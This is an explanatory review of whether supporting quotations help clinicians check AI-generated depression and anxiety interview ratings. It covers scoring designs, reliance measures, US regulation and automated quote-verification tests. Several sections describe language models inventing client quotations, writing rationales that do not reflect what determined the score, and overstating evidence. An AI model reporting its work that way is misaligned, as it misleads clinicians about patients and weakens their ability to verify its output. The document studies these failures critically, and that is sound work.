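# Do quotations from the interview help clinicians check and trust AI mental-health ratings?

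## Interview ratings, and what it means to check and trust them

A mental-health rating scale is a list of symptoms or questions, called items, with rules for scoring each one. Clinicians and researchers use these scales to judge how severe a person's depression or anxiety is, to follow it over time and, in drug trials, to decide whether a treatment works. For some scales, a trained interviewer talks to the client and then assigns the scores, while others are forms the client fills in.

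Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do this scoring from a transcript of the interview. Some systems also attach to each item score a short justification, called the rationale, and a few supporting quotations, which are either the client's own words or pointers to the lines where they occur. In a traceable assessment, every item score has both a rationale and quotations. The hope is that clinicians who see the client's words will catch the wrong scores, accept the right ones and trust the system about as much as it deserves.

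### From conversation to number

The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), published in 1979, has ten items. A clinician scores each from 0 to 6, so totals run from 0 to 60. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on 541 recorded MADRS interviews and gave the models the scale's wording for each item. The wording for "Reported Sadness" is as follows.

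| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Occasional sadness in keeping with the circumstances" |
| 2 | "Sad or low but brightens up without difficulty" |
| 4 | "Pervasive feelings of sadness or gloominess", though events still affect the mood |
| 6 | "Continuous or unvarying sadness, misery or despondency" |

These descriptions are the anchors. The odd scores have no anchors and mean "in between". The rating covers only the past week. The rater considers how intense the low mood was, how long it lasted and how much events could change it.

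Suppose a client says she has felt low every day but cheered up when her sister visited. Her daily low mood rules out a rating of 0, and her cheering up rules out 6. The choice between 2 and 4 depends on how easily her mood lifted, so a good interviewer asks about that. If her answer stays vague, the rater may settle on 3. The rating therefore depends heavily on the interviewer's questions, but Montgomery and Åsberg published the scale without any. *Development and reliability of a structured interview guide* describes questions that were later written for it.

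The PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire, instead scores low mood by how often it occurs, regardless of intensity. Clients normally complete the questionnaire themselves, and for this item they rate how often they have felt down, depressed or hopeless over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. In the version that counts days, these scores correspond to 0–1, 2–6, 7–11 and 12–14 days, so mild gloom on twelve days scores 3 and four terrible days score 1. A clinician or model that scores the item from an interview has to find the number of days in the conversation, and a remark such as "it's been a bad fortnight" fits a 1, a 2 or a 3.

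### Why trained raters disagree

Two trained clinicians can rate the same recording differently, one giving it a 2 and the other a 4. In *ADAPTS* (2026), Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, who build an automated rating system at the company Deliberate Solutions, attribute such differences to subjective judgement and to personal thresholds for what counts as, say, moderate. Habit and fatigue also shift raters' criteria over the months, so the raters in that project recalibrated every week. Separate interviews add more variation, because each clinician may draw out different facts. The study of the MADRS interview guide captured this variation by having both members of its 81 rater pairs interview the patient separately, for a total of 162 interviews.

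Researchers often summarise agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC). In plain words, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between clients, as opposed to differences between raters and random error:

ICC = variance between clients ÷ (variance between clients + variance between raters + error variance)

An ICC of 0.8, the minimum that Vail and colleagues set for their raters, means that about a fifth of the variation in ratings does not come from differences between clients. The ICC also depends on the sample. If all the clients are about equally ill, the same amount of rater disagreement produces a lower ICC because it makes up more of the total variation.

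Unlike an ordinary correlation, this form of the ICC falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Suppose one rater gives three clients 0, 2 and 4, and another gives them 2, 4 and 6. Their scores have the same order and spacing, so the correlation is 1.0. But they differ by a full anchor on every client, so the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.67. A language model can err in the same way, ranking clients well while scoring all of them too high.

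Researchers judge a model by comparing its scores with human scores, called reference ratings, which can themselves be wrong. In the interviews that Kebe and colleagues used, one trained research assistant rated each session. Vail and colleagues had single ratings for one of their two datasets, and asked an expert with 13 years' experience in reviewing ratings to rescore the interviews with the largest discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. The original human totals differed from the expert's by 26 points altogether, and the model's totals differed from the expert's by 22. That difference is too small, and the interviews too selectively chosen, to show that the model is the better rater. But a clinician who overrides a model's score may be right even when the new score disagrees with the reference rating.

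### Three questions about a rationale

The item-level prompt that Kebe and colleagues used requires the model to return a rating, an explanation of two or three sentences and the line numbers of the key utterances. A clinician can then ask whether the rationale and quotations match what the client said (source accuracy), whether the quotations, if accurate, are enough to justify the score (support), and whether the explanation reflects what determined the model's score (faithfulness). Some papers use "faithful" to mean source accuracy, but an explanation can have either property without the other.

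An invented transcript shows how. In line 41 the client says, "I've felt low pretty much every day." In line 44 she adds, "My sister came on Sunday and it lifted for an hour, but it took some doing." In line 60 she mentions that she was in hospital with depression last spring. A careful rater gives Reported Sadness a 4. Three different outputs for this item might look like this:

| Output | Source accuracy | Support | Faithfulness |
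|---|---|---|---|
| Score 4, quoting lines 41 and 44; the score really hangs on the hospital stay | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score 4, quoting line 41 alone; the score does hang on that line | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score 6, quoting the client as saying "nothing lifts it"; the score hangs on that phrase | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Although the output that quotes lines 41 and 44 looks faultless, its score stays at 4 if someone deletes both lines and runs the model again, and drops to 2 if they delete the mention of the hospital stay. That stay was last spring, outside the week the item covers, so the model reached a defensible score for a bad reason. Quoting line 41 alone is accurate but insufficient, because daily low mood fits a 2, a 4 or a 6 depending on whether it lifts. The phrase "nothing lifts it" would justify a 6 if the client had said it, but she didn't. The phrase is a confabulation, a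 statement in the output that the transcript does not contain.

A clinician can check source accuracy by finding the quoted line in the transcript, and support by applying the anchors. Reading the transcript cannot establish faithfulness, because the text is the same whatever led the model to its score. Faithfulness arguably matters little for a single score, because if the quoted words are real and sufficient, the score is right for that client however the model reached it. It matters more across many clients, because a model that adds points for old hospital stays will keep doing so, and the quotations will not reveal it.

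The output can also omit relevant evidence. If the model had scored 6 and quoted only line 41, a clinician who checked just the quoted words would miss the line that counts against a 6, three lines further down. Some evidence is also missing from any transcript. The MADRS item "Apparent Sadness" depends largely on face and posture, and Kebe and colleagues found it among the hardest for models to score.

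### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice as the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion. Researchers measure trust with questionnaire statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", and reliance by recording whether people follow or override the advice.

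Stated trust in an AI is only loosely related to agreement with it. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a trust scale explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These are correlations, and wary people may simply look at evidence more often. Still, they are a reason not to treat a rationale and a quotation as interchangeable.

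Verification means checking a score against the evidence, then accepting or correcting it. If two clinicians accept a 4, one after reading lines 41 and 44 and the other because the rationale sounded sensible, they rely on the score equally, but only the first has verified it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. If clinicians do the same, they will check less when they agree with a score, and will be most likely to miss errors that they and the model both make.

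The goal is calibrated trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. A high average trust rating is not evidence of calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so even the behavioural findings may not apply to clinicians working with a transcript.

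### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Without the first answer nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice already agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

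RSR = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

The example in the table uses invented numbers. A clinician scores 100 items, sees the model's scores and then finalises her own. Alone she is right on 60 items, and the model is right on 80. The table compares what happens when she sees only the model's scores with what happens when she also sees quotations.

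| Before the advice | Items | Right at the end, score only | Right at the end, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Clinician wrong, model right | 35 | 14 | 28 |
| Clinician right, model wrong | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 79 |

With quotations, RAIR doubles from 14/35 to 28/35 (0.40 to 0.80), and RSR halves from 12/15 to 6/15 (0.80 to 0.40). Accuracy still rises by eight points, because the model could correct her on 35 items and mislead her on only 15. She has become more compliant, which improves accuracy when the model is usually right. If the 35 and the 15 were swapped, as might happen with a group of clients for whom the model works badly, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by eight points. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, although wrongly accepting a low score for suicidal thoughts is far worse than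 getting appetite wrong. Her accuracy of 79 is also still below the 80 that the model reaches alone, so her reliance is not appropriate by the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, which requires person and AI together to outperform either one alone.

Some experiments have found versions of this trade-off, but not all. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half the reviews shown. Highlighting the words behind the advice raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR barely changed (72% to 69%, well within chance). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved appropriate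 reliance by two to four percentage points overall, with no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

To apply these measures to interview ratings, researchers have to define "right", for instance as within one point of the reference rating, because on a scale from 0 to 6 the clinician and the model can both be wrong in different directions. The clinician also has to score the item before seeing the model's score. If she only reviews finished ratings, researchers have no first answer to compare with and can't compute either ratio.

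### Independent review in US law

US law makes checking part of the test for whether some clinical software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals falls outside the device definition if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), recommends that developers show the relevant patient information, flag missing inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Supporting quotations would cover only part of that. In one of the guidance's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the criterion because users cannot see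 the full study reports or learn which studies best match the patient. Software that gives a specific diagnosis generally fails a separate criterion, even if professionals can review the basis for it, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA says it is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design allows independent review.

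## How a score is linked to the client's words

Software transcribes the recording, identifies who is speaking and finds the passages relevant to each item. A model then scores those passages, and the clinician sees the score with a quotation. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a score or quotation that looks like ordinary evidence to the clinician.

Developers link scores to the client's words in different ways. LlaMADRS (Kebe and colleagues) sends a model one request per MADRS item and gets back a score, an explanation and line numbers. ADAPTS (Vail and colleagues) also handles each symptom separately, but uses the Hamilton scales for depression (HAM-D) and anxiety (HAM-A), which clinicians also score from an interview. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares models' accuracy on two kinds of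 interview with the same students, to see how far it depends on the interviewer's questions. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) fills in the PHQ-8 from an interview and records the evidence behind every score. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) scores recordings of drug-trial interviews and flags human ratings that look wrong.

### From recording to labelled transcript

All five teams transcribed their recordings with versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper sometimes produces text when nobody is speaking, a particular problem here because people with severe depression may pause for a long time before they answer. Vail and colleagues therefore remove silent stretches before transcription. They also match each word to its time in the recording, because the time stamps otherwise gradually stop matching the speech.

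Automatic transcripts still contain ordinary mishearings. Fodor and colleagues transcribed eight interviews by hand and compared these transcripts with the automatic ones. On average, about three-quarters of the distinct words in either version of an utterance appeared in both. Many of the differences are probably harmless, but a missing "not" reverses an answer. A quotation can therefore match the transcript word for word and still misreport what the client said, and a clinician can find the error only by checking the recording.

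The software also has to identify who said what. Speech tools separate the voices but give them anonymous labels such as "speaker 1". ADAPTS labels the speaker whose opening questions resemble the standard Hamilton questions as the clinician, and the other as the patient. Chen and Peng had an easier task because a virtual interviewer with a known set of 85 questions conducted their interviews. They matched utterances to that list and corrected unclear files by hand.

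A reader will notice at once if the software swaps the speakers throughout, but a single mislabeled line is harder to spot. If the software labels the clinician's question "So you've been feeling hopeless?" as the client's words, the client appears to have admitted feeling hopeless.

### Finding the passages for each item

Next, the software has to find the parts of a 30- to 40-minute conversation that are relevant to each item. Fodor and colleagues give GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the whole transcript and the standard interview questions for one item. The model returns the numbers of the first and last lines of each relevant passage. On 14 interviews that people had labelled, it reached an F1 score of 0.983. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses relevant lines and when it includes irrelevant ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, reached only 0.615. With a model that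 weak, many scores would be based on the wrong part of the interview, even if the scoring itself were good.

GPT-4.1's result is due in large part to the interviews following a script. The prompt also tells the model to leave out content that is "merely thematically similar" to the item's questions. If a client mentions a suicidal thought while talking about her sleep, the remark may be placed only in the sleep segment, and the model that scores suicidal thoughts then never receives it. Kebe and colleagues also cut the interview into segments, so LlaMADRS has the same risk.

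ADAPTS avoids these cuts by having each of its "agents", which are separate model requests with their own instructions, search the entire transcript for one symptom. This makes the input long, and language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, so ADAPTS can still miss a relevant remark.

HiMA-MDD sits between the two. It treats each question and its answer as a unit with an identifier, such as QA716_020. A model marks which items each exchange is relevant to and whether the exchange supports the symptom, contradicts it or leaves it uncertain. The software then gives each of four specialist agents a limited selection of exchanges for the group of symptoms it covers. Chen and Peng compared these separate selections with a pool of evidence shared by all four agents. The average error in the total score, which runs from 0 to 24, was 4.07 points with separate selections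 and 4.25 with the shared pool. The difference is small for 56 interviews, and the two arrangements also supplied different amounts of text.

Recording contradictory evidence is unusual. Kebe and colleagues ask for two or three utterances "supporting your assessment", and Li and colleagues ask for utterances that support the model's reasoning. Because such instructions ask only for supporting evidence, a model that gave the client in the invented transcript a 6 could follow them perfectly and never mention her sister's visit.

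In *Dep-LLM*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort the interview by life themes, such as family, work and medical history, rather than by rating-scale item, and combine the themes into a single diagnosis. They did this because models that read a whole interview at once gave superficial reasons, such as "a generally positive outlook". The themes produce more specific reasons, but a clinician cannot check them against a rating scale's anchors because no item has a score.

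### Evidence first or score first

The model scores an item by comparing the passages with the anchors, and it does this more accurately when the prompt explains them. Kebe and colleagues tested one model with and without the scale's descriptions and worked examples. Its average error per item was 0.88 points with both and 1.15 with neither.

The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece depends on what comes before it. The LlaMADRS prompt puts the rating first, followed by the explanation and the line numbers. The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the rating, and the model may simply pick lines that fit it. Sixteen of the 25 models that Kebe and colleagues tested write long working notes before they answer, and evidence can influence the rating at that stage, but those notes are separate from the explanation that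 accompanies the score.

ADAPTS reverses the order by requiring each agent to find the relevant dialogue, then write a justification that cites the patient's words, and only then give a score. The evidence can therefore affect the score, but a test of faithfulness is needed to show that it did.

Li and colleagues also describe their method as evidence first, and their prompt does tell the model to find evidence before it gives a confidence rating from 1 to 9, the key utterances and the interviewer's question that prompted them. But the output format in the same prompt puts "Prediction" first and the explanation and utterances after it. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models they used, writes no working notes, so if it follows the format, it answers yes or no before it quotes anything. The output format therefore shows whether the evidence really comes first, while the description of a system may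 not.

HiMA-MDD separates the two jobs more firmly by using one request to select the evidence and a later one to score it. Another agent then reviews all eight scores for problems such as missing information about how often a symptom occurs or the same remark counted towards two symptoms, and it can send items back once for rescoring. With this review and rescoring, the system correctly classified 45 of the 56 participants as above or below the depression cut-off, compared with 43 without them, a difference too small to establish that the review helps.

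None of these studies tested both orders on the same interviews, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures which order is better. The argument for putting evidence first is based on how models generate text.

### From the model's output to the clinician's screen

The model returns its answer in fixed fields so that other software can read it. In the LlaMADRS tests, some models used up their space on working notes and never produced a usable score. One failed on about 176 of the 541 interviews when asked for a total. These failures are easy to detect, but a wrong line number is harder to notice because the output is still in a valid format.

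Line numbers still have an advantage over copied text. A model that copies out the client's words, as in the study by Li and colleagues, can alter them. If it returns a line number instead, the software can fetch the original line, so the words on the screen at least match the transcript. The display should also include the interviewer's question, because the client's answer in a structured interview may be only "yes".

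The score can also change after the model has written the rationale. Chen and Peng add an optional calibration step, in which statistical models trained on earlier participants adjust each item score. This reduced the average error in the total from 3.96 to 3.41 points. But the adjustment does not change the evidence record, so a clinician could see a 2 beside a rationale written for a 3, with no explanation of the difference. A display that uses calibrated scores should also show the original score.

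### How accurate the designs are

The table gives the main results. "Error" is the average gap between the model's total and the human total, whether the model's is higher or lower. The scales, clients and reference ratings differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Source | Interviews | Link from score to words | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kebe and colleagues | 541, with 277 psychiatric inpatients | Line numbers, after the score | Error of 3.80 on a 60-point scale (Qwen 2.5 72B) |
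| Li and colleagues | Two each with 110 students | Copied utterances, after the yes or no | Correlation of 0.90 or 0.57, depending on the interview (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Chen and Peng | 56 test interviews by a virtual interviewer | Identified exchanges, selected before scoring | Error of 3.96 on a 24-point scale, or 3.41 after calibration |
| Vail and colleagues | 204, from two studies | Cited justification, before the score | Best ICC of 0.844 for depression and 0.926 for anxiety |
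| Fodor and colleagues | 1,602 from drug trials, 251 of them for testing | None | Error of 2.96 on a 60-point scale |

Kebe and colleagues found that models did much better when they scored the ten items separately and the software added up the scores. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the error fell from 5.53 points with a single request for the total to 3.80 with separate items. Invalid outputs cannot explain this, since that model produced none. However, the separate requests included the anchors and seven worked examples for each item, while the request for a total included only the item names, the severity bands and three examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the anchors.

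Reviewing scores item by item also lets a clinician see errors that a good total can hide. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by an average of 0.74 points per item. Ten such errors in the same direction would put the total off by 7.4 points, but the actual error was 3.80 points because many errors cancelled out.

In ADAPTS, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. On the anxiety scale, Gemini 3 Pro was off by 2.2 points on average and Llama Scout 4 by 16.6, although both used the same division into symptoms. Vail and colleagues also tried adding experts' scoring conventions, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious external cause, to the depression prompts. Errors fell for two of the five models and rose for the other three. The abstract reports an ICC of 0.877 with these conventions, but the results section lists that figure as the ordinary correlation for DeepSeek R1. The model's ICC for absolute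 agreement was 0.774, because it ranked patients well but its scores were too high or too low overall.

Fodor and colleagues' system has the smallest error on the MADRS, but it gives no rationale or quotations. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 1,100 of the trial interviews to output numbers. On the same test interviews, GPT-4.1 with the LlaMADRS prompt had a larger error, 4.04, but could explain its scores. The gap was widest on suicidal thoughts, where RoBERTa's scores correlated 0.81 with the reviewers' and GPT-4.1's correlated 0.59. Fodor and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's safety restrictions made it cautious on this item. A developer could use another model to find quotations for RoBERTa's scores, but those quotations would have played no part in the scoring.

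Fodor and colleagues also used the scores to look for faulty human ratings. Each test set held about 305 interviews, 30 of which a review team had judged problematic. When the software compared the original ratings with the reviewers' own scores, it caught 24 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 12 sound interviews. The team had used the same differences in scores to decide which interviews were problematic, which makes this result less impressive. With RoBERTa's scores in place of the reviewers', the software caught about 8 of the 30 and wrongly flagged about 36, so fewer than one flag in five was right. The flags come without quotations, so someone would have to go back to the interview to check whether each one was right.

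### Interviews that ask the scale's own questions

High accuracy may depend more on the interviewer's questions than on the model's ability. Li and colleagues call an evaluation a "mirror" when the interviewer asks directly about each criterion and the model predicts the scores for those criteria from the answers. If an interviewer asks whether someone has felt sad nearly every day for two weeks and the person says yes, the model has little left to infer. The human rating and the model's prediction come from the same words, so they are bound to agree. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. Li and colleagues name an earlier version of LlaMADRS as an example.

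To measure the effect, they interviewed 110 students twice in one session. The first interview covered the student's life history, including study, relationships, health and plans. The second was a structured interview with ten yes-or-no questions about depression, and the answers supplied the reference ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's symptom counts from the structured interview correlated 0.90 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.57 for its counts from the life history. The students had also filled in the PHQ-9, which has one more item than the PHQ-8. Against that separate measure, the correlations were similar, at 0.53 for the structured interview and 0.55 for the life history.

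The PHQ-9 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The reference ratings themselves correlated only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also have correlated at about 0.58 with it, which left little room for the structured interview to show an advantage. Participants were also only mildly affected, averaging fewer than two of the ten symptoms. A yes-or-no question also requires less judgment than a MADRS item, where the rater still has to choose among seven levels.

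Li and colleagues conclude that mirror evaluations test reliability, meaning whether the model agrees with another rater of the same interview. Knowing this is useful to a clinician who reviews ratings of structured interviews, but she can't use it to judge how well the model would rate an ordinary appointment, where nobody works through a set list of questions.

Quotations are also less dependable in the looser interview. When GPT-4 Turbo read the life histories, only 37% of the symptoms it reported were present according to the reference, compared with 90% for the structured interviews. Li and colleagues counted 331 utterances that the model quoted as evidence for symptoms marked absent in the reference, and 249 for symptoms marked present. One student said that he or she ate a lot on some days and on others "I just drink coffee", and the model reported a disturbance of appetite.

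HiMA-MDD faces this harder kind of test. Its virtual interviewer asks general questions, and the reference is a questionnaire that the participant filled in. This may partly explain why its error, relative to the length of the scale, is larger than the errors on the MADRS. Its elaborate design had a limited advantage over a single plain request to the same model. The plain request had an error of 4.54 points, compared with 3.96 for the uncalibrated system, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of 35 interviews, the plain request had a slightly smaller error (3.91 against 3.97), but HiMA-MDD classified more participants correctly (30 against 25).

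### "I hit rock bottom"

Chen and Peng print the evidence record for one participant whom HiMA-MDD rated 3 for depressed mood. The record contains two exchanges. In one, the interviewer asks how the participant has been feeling lately. The participant mentions "ups, down, depression", money and going back to school, then says, "You can say I hit rock bottom. And I'm starting my life over again." In the other, the participant mentions a diagnosis, wonders whether they can pull out of it and doubts that the medication helps. The rationale cites "frequent and strong evidence" of low mood. The participant's own questionnaire answer was also 3.

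The quotations are clearly relevant to low mood. But a 3 on the PHQ-8 means the symptom was present nearly every day of the past fortnight, and neither quotation contains a number of days. "Lately" is vague, and "ups" suggests that some days were better. Hitting rock bottom could describe a single terrible day, perhaps already past, since the participant is now starting over. These words alone are consistent with a 1, a 2 or a 3. Hitting rock bottom would count for more on the MADRS, which also rates intensity.

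Nothing the participant said corresponds to the word "frequent" in the rationale. The model may have counted gloomy remarks instead of gloomy days. Its rationale for the same participant's feelings of failure has the same weakness. It describes several statements of guilt and regret as "consistent and frequent", though they are mostly about past mistakes.

HiMA-MDD has two safeguards against this. The specialist agents must indicate when information about frequency is missing, and the review checks for the same gap. Yet the record marks the evidence for depressed mood as sufficient, and the only related revision request was about overlap with the loss-of-interest item. The printed quotations contain ellipses, so the full answers may contain more detail, and a clinician would want to read them.

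The score may also depend on information that quotations cannot show. For depressed mood and three other items, HiMA-MDD also gives its agents descriptions of the participant's voice and a label from a separate model that estimates depression from speech. A clinician cannot tell from the quotations whether that label helped raise the score to 3.

The matching questionnaire answer shows that the score was right, but the participant answered from memory of the whole fortnight, which the quotations do not record. If the participant had ticked 2, the score would have been wrong, and the same quotations and rationale would have looked just as convincing. A clinician should ask the client on how many days the low mood occurred or, if the client can no longer be reached, treat low mood as established and its frequency as unknown.

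### Which errors a reader of quotations can catch

| What went wrong | Can the quotations expose it? |
|---|---|
| The model invented the client's words | Yes, if the clinician looks up the line |
| The words concern a different symptom | Yes |
| The words concern a different period | Yes, if the quotation includes the time |
| The software misheard the client or mixed up the speakers | Rarely; it usually takes the recording |
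| The model left out evidence against the score | No; it takes the rest of the transcript |
| The client's tone or behaviour contradicted the words | No; it takes the recording, or having been there |
| The interview never covered the relevant facts | No; it takes another source |

Li and colleagues give examples of errors that a reader can catch. GPT-4 Turbo cited a student's remark about needing "tutoring and more help" as evidence of a depressive symptom. It also cited "we've noticed a history of mental illness in my family", which is about relatives. The models also tended to treat distress that had passed or was improving as current. A clinician will spot this only if the model keeps words such as "last year" in the quotation.

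Omissions are harder to catch. "I barely slept" supports a high score, but under the conventions that Vail and colleagues added, sleeplessness doesn't count if it was caused by roadworks outside the window. If the client mentioned the roadworks two lines later and the model left that out, a clinician reading only the quotation couldn't tell that anything was missing.

The text doesn't record tone or behaviour. Vail and colleagues therefore left out of their automated ratings the three items on slowed movement, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview. Kebe and colleagues kept Apparent Sadness because the interviewer asks what other people have noticed about the patient's appearance. The model can quote the patient's answer, but that answer is only a second-hand report of how the patient looked.

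Some relevant facts never come up in an interview. One student in the study by Li and colleagues said in the life-history interview, "I'm not a picky eater at all", and described healthy habits. GPT-4 Turbo sensibly rated the student's appetite as unchanged. In the structured interview that followed, the same student reported a change. Checking the rating against the life-history transcript would not have revealed the error.

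Suppose, for example, that a model gets 10 of 100 item scores wrong: four because it overlooked a relevant remark, two because it invented a quotation, two because it quoted a remark about another symptom, and two because it quoted a remark about an earlier period. A clinician who checks only the quotations can find at most 6 of the 10 errors, and only if she looks up the quoted lines in the transcript. Otherwise she will also miss the invented quotations and can find at most 4. Reading the whole segment for each item would let her find some of the four overlooked remarks, provided that the software put them in the right segments, but it would take up much of the time that the quotations should save.

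## Automated tests of whether quotations support the claims

Software can do some of this checking before a clinician sees the output. It can check whether each quotation appears in the transcript, and a second model can judge whether the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to answers from language models. The sources were medical guidelines, which are much easier to quote from than a client's speech, so the test conditions were probably favourable.

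### Four stages, from claim to support

The four guidelines are American and cover the prevention of heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote three questions on each of 74 subsections, for a total of 222. One was a request for a fact, one was about an invented patient and one was about how to discuss the topic with a patient. One model selected the relevant guideline sections for every question in advance, and 14 models answered from the same sections, so differences between their answers don't come from how the sections were selected. Their instructions were to write two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim.

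The test has four stages:

1. Software splits each answer into sentences, and a model keeps the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checks that each claim has a citation. A citation counts only for the claim just before it.
3. Software checks that the quotation appears in the cited section.
4. A model acting as judge reads the question, the claim and its quotations. It decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

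A claim that fails any stage drops out. The table shows the percentage of all claims left after each stage for six of the models.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
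| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on whether their quotations were real, at 98.0% and 98.3%, but GPT-5.4 did twice as well on full support. Checking only whether the quotations were real would have missed this difference. The weakest models made more basic errors. About 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the cited section, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim.

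Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test twice. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. The table shows each model's lowest score of the three runs, but the gap between the models hardly changed.

### Real quotations, partial support

Claude Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 645 claims. The judge found 244 of them fully supported, 399 partly supported and 2 unsupported. When support was incomplete, the model had usually added a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation mentions the aspirin and pre-eclampsia but not when to start. In 40 claims, the model stated a recommendation more firmly than the guideline did.

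Among claims with real quotations, the quotations fully supported 38% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Claim length explains only a small part of this difference. Claude Opus 5 writes many long claims, which make more points and so need more support. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, its quotations fully supported 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, with its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have been about 45%.

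Most of the missing evidence was in the text the models had already read. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections again for passages that supported the whole claim. It found them for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims in which Claude Opus 5 had added a detail. With the new passages counted, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Software confirmed that the new passages were verbatim, but the model that found them also decided that they were sufficient, so the 85.1% may be too high. Still, the result suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly had grounds for the extra details but quoted too little.

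Changing the prompt to ask for a passage that supports every point of the claim, instead of a short passage, also raised full support, to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Across all the models, quotations became about 27% longer, so clinicians would have more to read.

Both remedies search only for text that supports the claim. This matters little for guidelines, which rarely contradict themselves, but a developer working with interviews would also need to search for lines that count against the score.

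### What string matching can settle

The third stage uses string matching, in which software searches the cited text for the quotation, character by character. Zhang and colleagues also accept two kinds of near match. The first ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and similar formatting. The second allows an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the source in the same order. This second kind ignores pieces of fewer than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones.

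Matching a quotation against the transcript word for word needs no judgement and gives the same result every time. It catches made-up quotations, but it doesn't test what the words mean, so it can pass a quotation that reverses the client's meaning. If a client says, "I wouldn't say I feel hopeless about the future," the quotation "I feel hopeless about the future" is an exact match. If she says, "I've felt low since the weekend, but I still see friends nearly every day," a test that allows ellipses would pass the quotation "I've felt low … nearly every day."

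A developer can prevent both errors by displaying the client's whole sentence, which is easy if the system returns line numbers. The software should also search only the client's turns, because otherwise it will also match phrases from the interviewer's questions.

A successful match may also reassure readers more than it should. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took the mere presence of a citation as proof.

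### What an AI judge can get wrong

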